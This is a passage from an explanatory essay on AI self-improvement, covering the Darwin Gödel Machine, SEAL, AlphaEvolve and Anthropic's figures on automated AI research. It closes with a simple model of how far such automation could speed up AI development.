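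The machine must therefore ignore every improvement it can't prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find. For a language model, the axioms would probably be a bigger problem. Whether a change to its weights is an improvement depends on what people write and ask, so a proof would need axioms or observations that contain a lot of information about this. The information argument implies that reasoning can't supply that information.

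### Testing the change instead

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself, but tested its changes instead of requiring proof that they would help. They consider such proof impossible in practice. For example, even a tool for running tests, which seems bound to help an AI that writes code, may confuse the model, depending on its training.

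Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the software around it, such as prompts, tools and a routine for tackling a task. The first agent can only run commands and edit files. Each round has three steps:

- The system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but gives every agent some chance.
- The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement to its own code and makes it.
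- The new agent takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, scored worse than their parents. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse. So did a version in which the first agent made all the changes, which suggests that better agents also made better changes.

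The table shows the results after 80 rounds. Polyglot is a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages.

| Benchmark | Model inside the agent | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, swapped in afterwards | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini, swapped in afterwards | 23.0% | 33.0% |
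| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. One let the agent view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another had it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt. The gains carried over to other models. But choosing the best of many agents on a small test also selects for luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark.

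The weights stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left that for future work because training a large model takes so much computation. Even without training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Later systems give agents more freedom. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in Hyperagents, the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

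These systems come close to Yudkowsky's idea of seed AI, but the code they rewrite does not include the model's weights, which provide most of the systems' capability.

### Training data and settings

AI systems that change the weights usually do so by changing what goes into training. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort self-improving systems by whether they can change their weights, training data, objective, architecture or code. They point out that for most of the history of machine learning, only the weights changed automatically, and people set nearly everything else.

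In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and prompts it to list implications. Fine-tuning on these statements updates the model's weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL then trains the model to write more statements like those that led to the best answers, so the model gradually gets better at writing text it can learn from.

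This raised accuracy on the questions from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own statements also worked better as training data than statements by GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

In another experiment, a model with about a billion weights chose how to fine-tune itself on puzzles from ARC, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. It decided how to make extra examples, such as by rotating or flipping puzzles, and chose settings such as the learning rate. After practice, 29 of its 40 choices (72.5%) led to a correct answer, up from 8 (20%). The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The best settings chosen by people still did better.

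SEAL doesn't show the model its own weights. Zweiger and colleagues call showing them infeasible, since a model with a billion weights would have to read at least a billion numbers. A designer could instead use tools to inspect a few weights at a time, as human researchers do, but SEAL provides no such tools. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a model's instructions for changing itself could in principle be any program. Both SEAL and the experiments in that paper restrict those instructions to training data and settings, and a fixed procedure then updates the weights.

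### Training code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, can change whole programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models receive earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then stores it so that later prompts can build on it.

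AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies matrices when Google trains Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Tuning a kernel had previously taken engineers months, but AlphaEvolve did it in days.

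A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%, so large savings would require improvements to many parts of the code.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on a method from 1969. Gemini wrote a better program for finding the procedure, rather than working it out by reasoning. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, Gemini changed the optimiser and the starting values, and added a term to the objective to push each number towards a whole or half number. Gradient-based training then found the numbers.

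Novikov and colleagues expect it to be best to write a short program that constructs the solution directly when the solution is highly symmetric, and a program that searches for it otherwise. Their hypothesis is about mathematical problems, but it fits the earlier contrast between adders and language models.

There is less evidence about architecture. An illustration of AlphaEvolve shows it increasing the number of blocks in a small image classifier from three to six, which is not really a new design. In late 2025, Weston and Foerster described the search for AI that improves its own architecture and code as still at a very early stage.

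### A formula instead of a network

AI systems can also write explicit programs that compete with trained networks. In Google's data centres, software has to assign each job to a machine. If a job takes nearly all of a machine's processors but little of its memory, the rest of the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a formula that gives each machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processing power the job needs divided by the amount the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 8 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 5 processors and 40 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.1, and scores about −9. The job therefore goes to the first machine. The second machine would have been left with 36 gigabytes of free memory but only one free processor.

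According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. They chose it over training a network to make the decision with deep reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and engineers could understand it, debug it and predict what it would do.

AlphaEvolve's formula is a success for an explicit program on a problem of great practical value. But the formula uses only two ratios, and AlphaEvolve found it by testing candidates in a simulator built from past workloads. It replaced an older formula rather than a network. The result supports the view that designers do well on tasks with a short rule, and shows that some of these rules are still undiscovered. It doesn't show that a program could replace a network on a task that depends on a billion facts.

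AlphaEvolve did better with more capable language models, so this kind of search should improve as models do. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced in 2026 that AlphaEvolve was generally available to Google Cloud customers.

### Automated research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. The figures are self-reported, and some rely on Claude's judgement of its own work.

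Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

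A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, so the original version left a lot of room for improvement. Experts had already optimised Google's kernel, and improving it further saved only 1% of training time. The two results came from different systems almost a year apart, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a 52-fold gain on a small model is weak evidence of how much an AI could speed up the training of a large one.

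Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project. They studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of a gap they closed:

share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 total hours, using about $18,000 of computation. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

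AI systems also seem to be getting better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

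In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the 26% figure on 17 October.

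The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the models improve as a result. An AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and still barely speed up progress if the remaining tasks or waiting for experiments took most of the time.

### Rewriting weights by reasoning

The table sorts the main examples by what the AI changed.

| What the AI changed | Example | How people or software judged the change | Source of the final weights |
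|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The 5-parameter adder | Tests on 10,010 sums | The AI agent, perhaps with help from search |
| Training data and settings | SEAL | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Training code | AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | Running time | Gradient-based training |
| Architecture | AlphaEvolve's image classifier | Accuracy | Gradient-based training |
| Software around the model | Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding benchmarks | Unchanged |

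No AI in these cases improved a large model by working out better weights and writing them in. The adder is the only example in which the AI set the weights itself. Zweiger and colleagues mention older research on self-referential networks, which modify their own weights. These networks learn through training how to make the changes, so they are more like weight generators than like a designer who reasons about each weight.

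This is weak evidence of what a superhuman designer would do. Today's systems don't understand large networks much better than people do, so they may avoid designing weights directly for the same reason people do. The experiments also gave them little opportunity to try. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights frozen, SEAL let its model choose only training data and settings, and AlphaEvolve edits programs of up to a few hundred lines.

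Some numbers show how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a superhuman designer would find it worthwhile to rewrite weights by reasoning. Even if it would, today's much weaker systems would almost certainly not be doing so yet, say with a probability of 98%. If it wouldn't, the probability is 100%. After learning that none of them do, the person should lower the estimate to

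(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 19.7%

A more informative version of Anthropic's speed test would give each new model the same trained network, tools for inspecting it and a fixed amount of computation. The model would have to reduce the network's errors as much as possible by editing the weights, training the network further or both. It would be evidence against the bitter-lesson argument if better models increasingly chose editing and got better results from it, and evidence for the argument if they kept choosing training even as they came to understand the network much better.

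### What this means for forecasts

Forecasts for the next few years mostly concern systems not far beyond today's. If these systems improve their successors through training, they will have to wait for training runs. Let p be the share of development time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. Development as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, with four months for programming and analysis and two for the main training run. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times faster, the whole process takes 2.4 months, which is 2.5 times as fast. If AI makes them 100 times faster, the whole process is 2.9 times as fast, and the speedup can't exceed 3 as long as the training run takes two months.

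AI can also shorten the training run itself. A 1% saving, like the one from AlphaEvolve's kernel, shortens a two-month run by a little over half a day. But if a 52-fold speed-up worked on a large model, the same run would take just over a day. If programming and analysis were also ten times faster, the whole process would take about two weeks. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on how far gains in small experiments carry over to large models that experts have already optimised.

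Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, argues that research depends on messy work with data and that progress is too closely tied to computation to become a self-sustaining loop. It also predicted that progress would not obviously accelerate, which now looks doubtful. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. The point about computation has held up better, and Anthropic lists chip and energy shortages among the things that could slow progress.

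The software around the model is an exception, because an AI can improve it without a training run. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its scores this way. A forecaster who watched only training runs would miss such gains, but Zhang and colleagues expect the underlying model to limit them.
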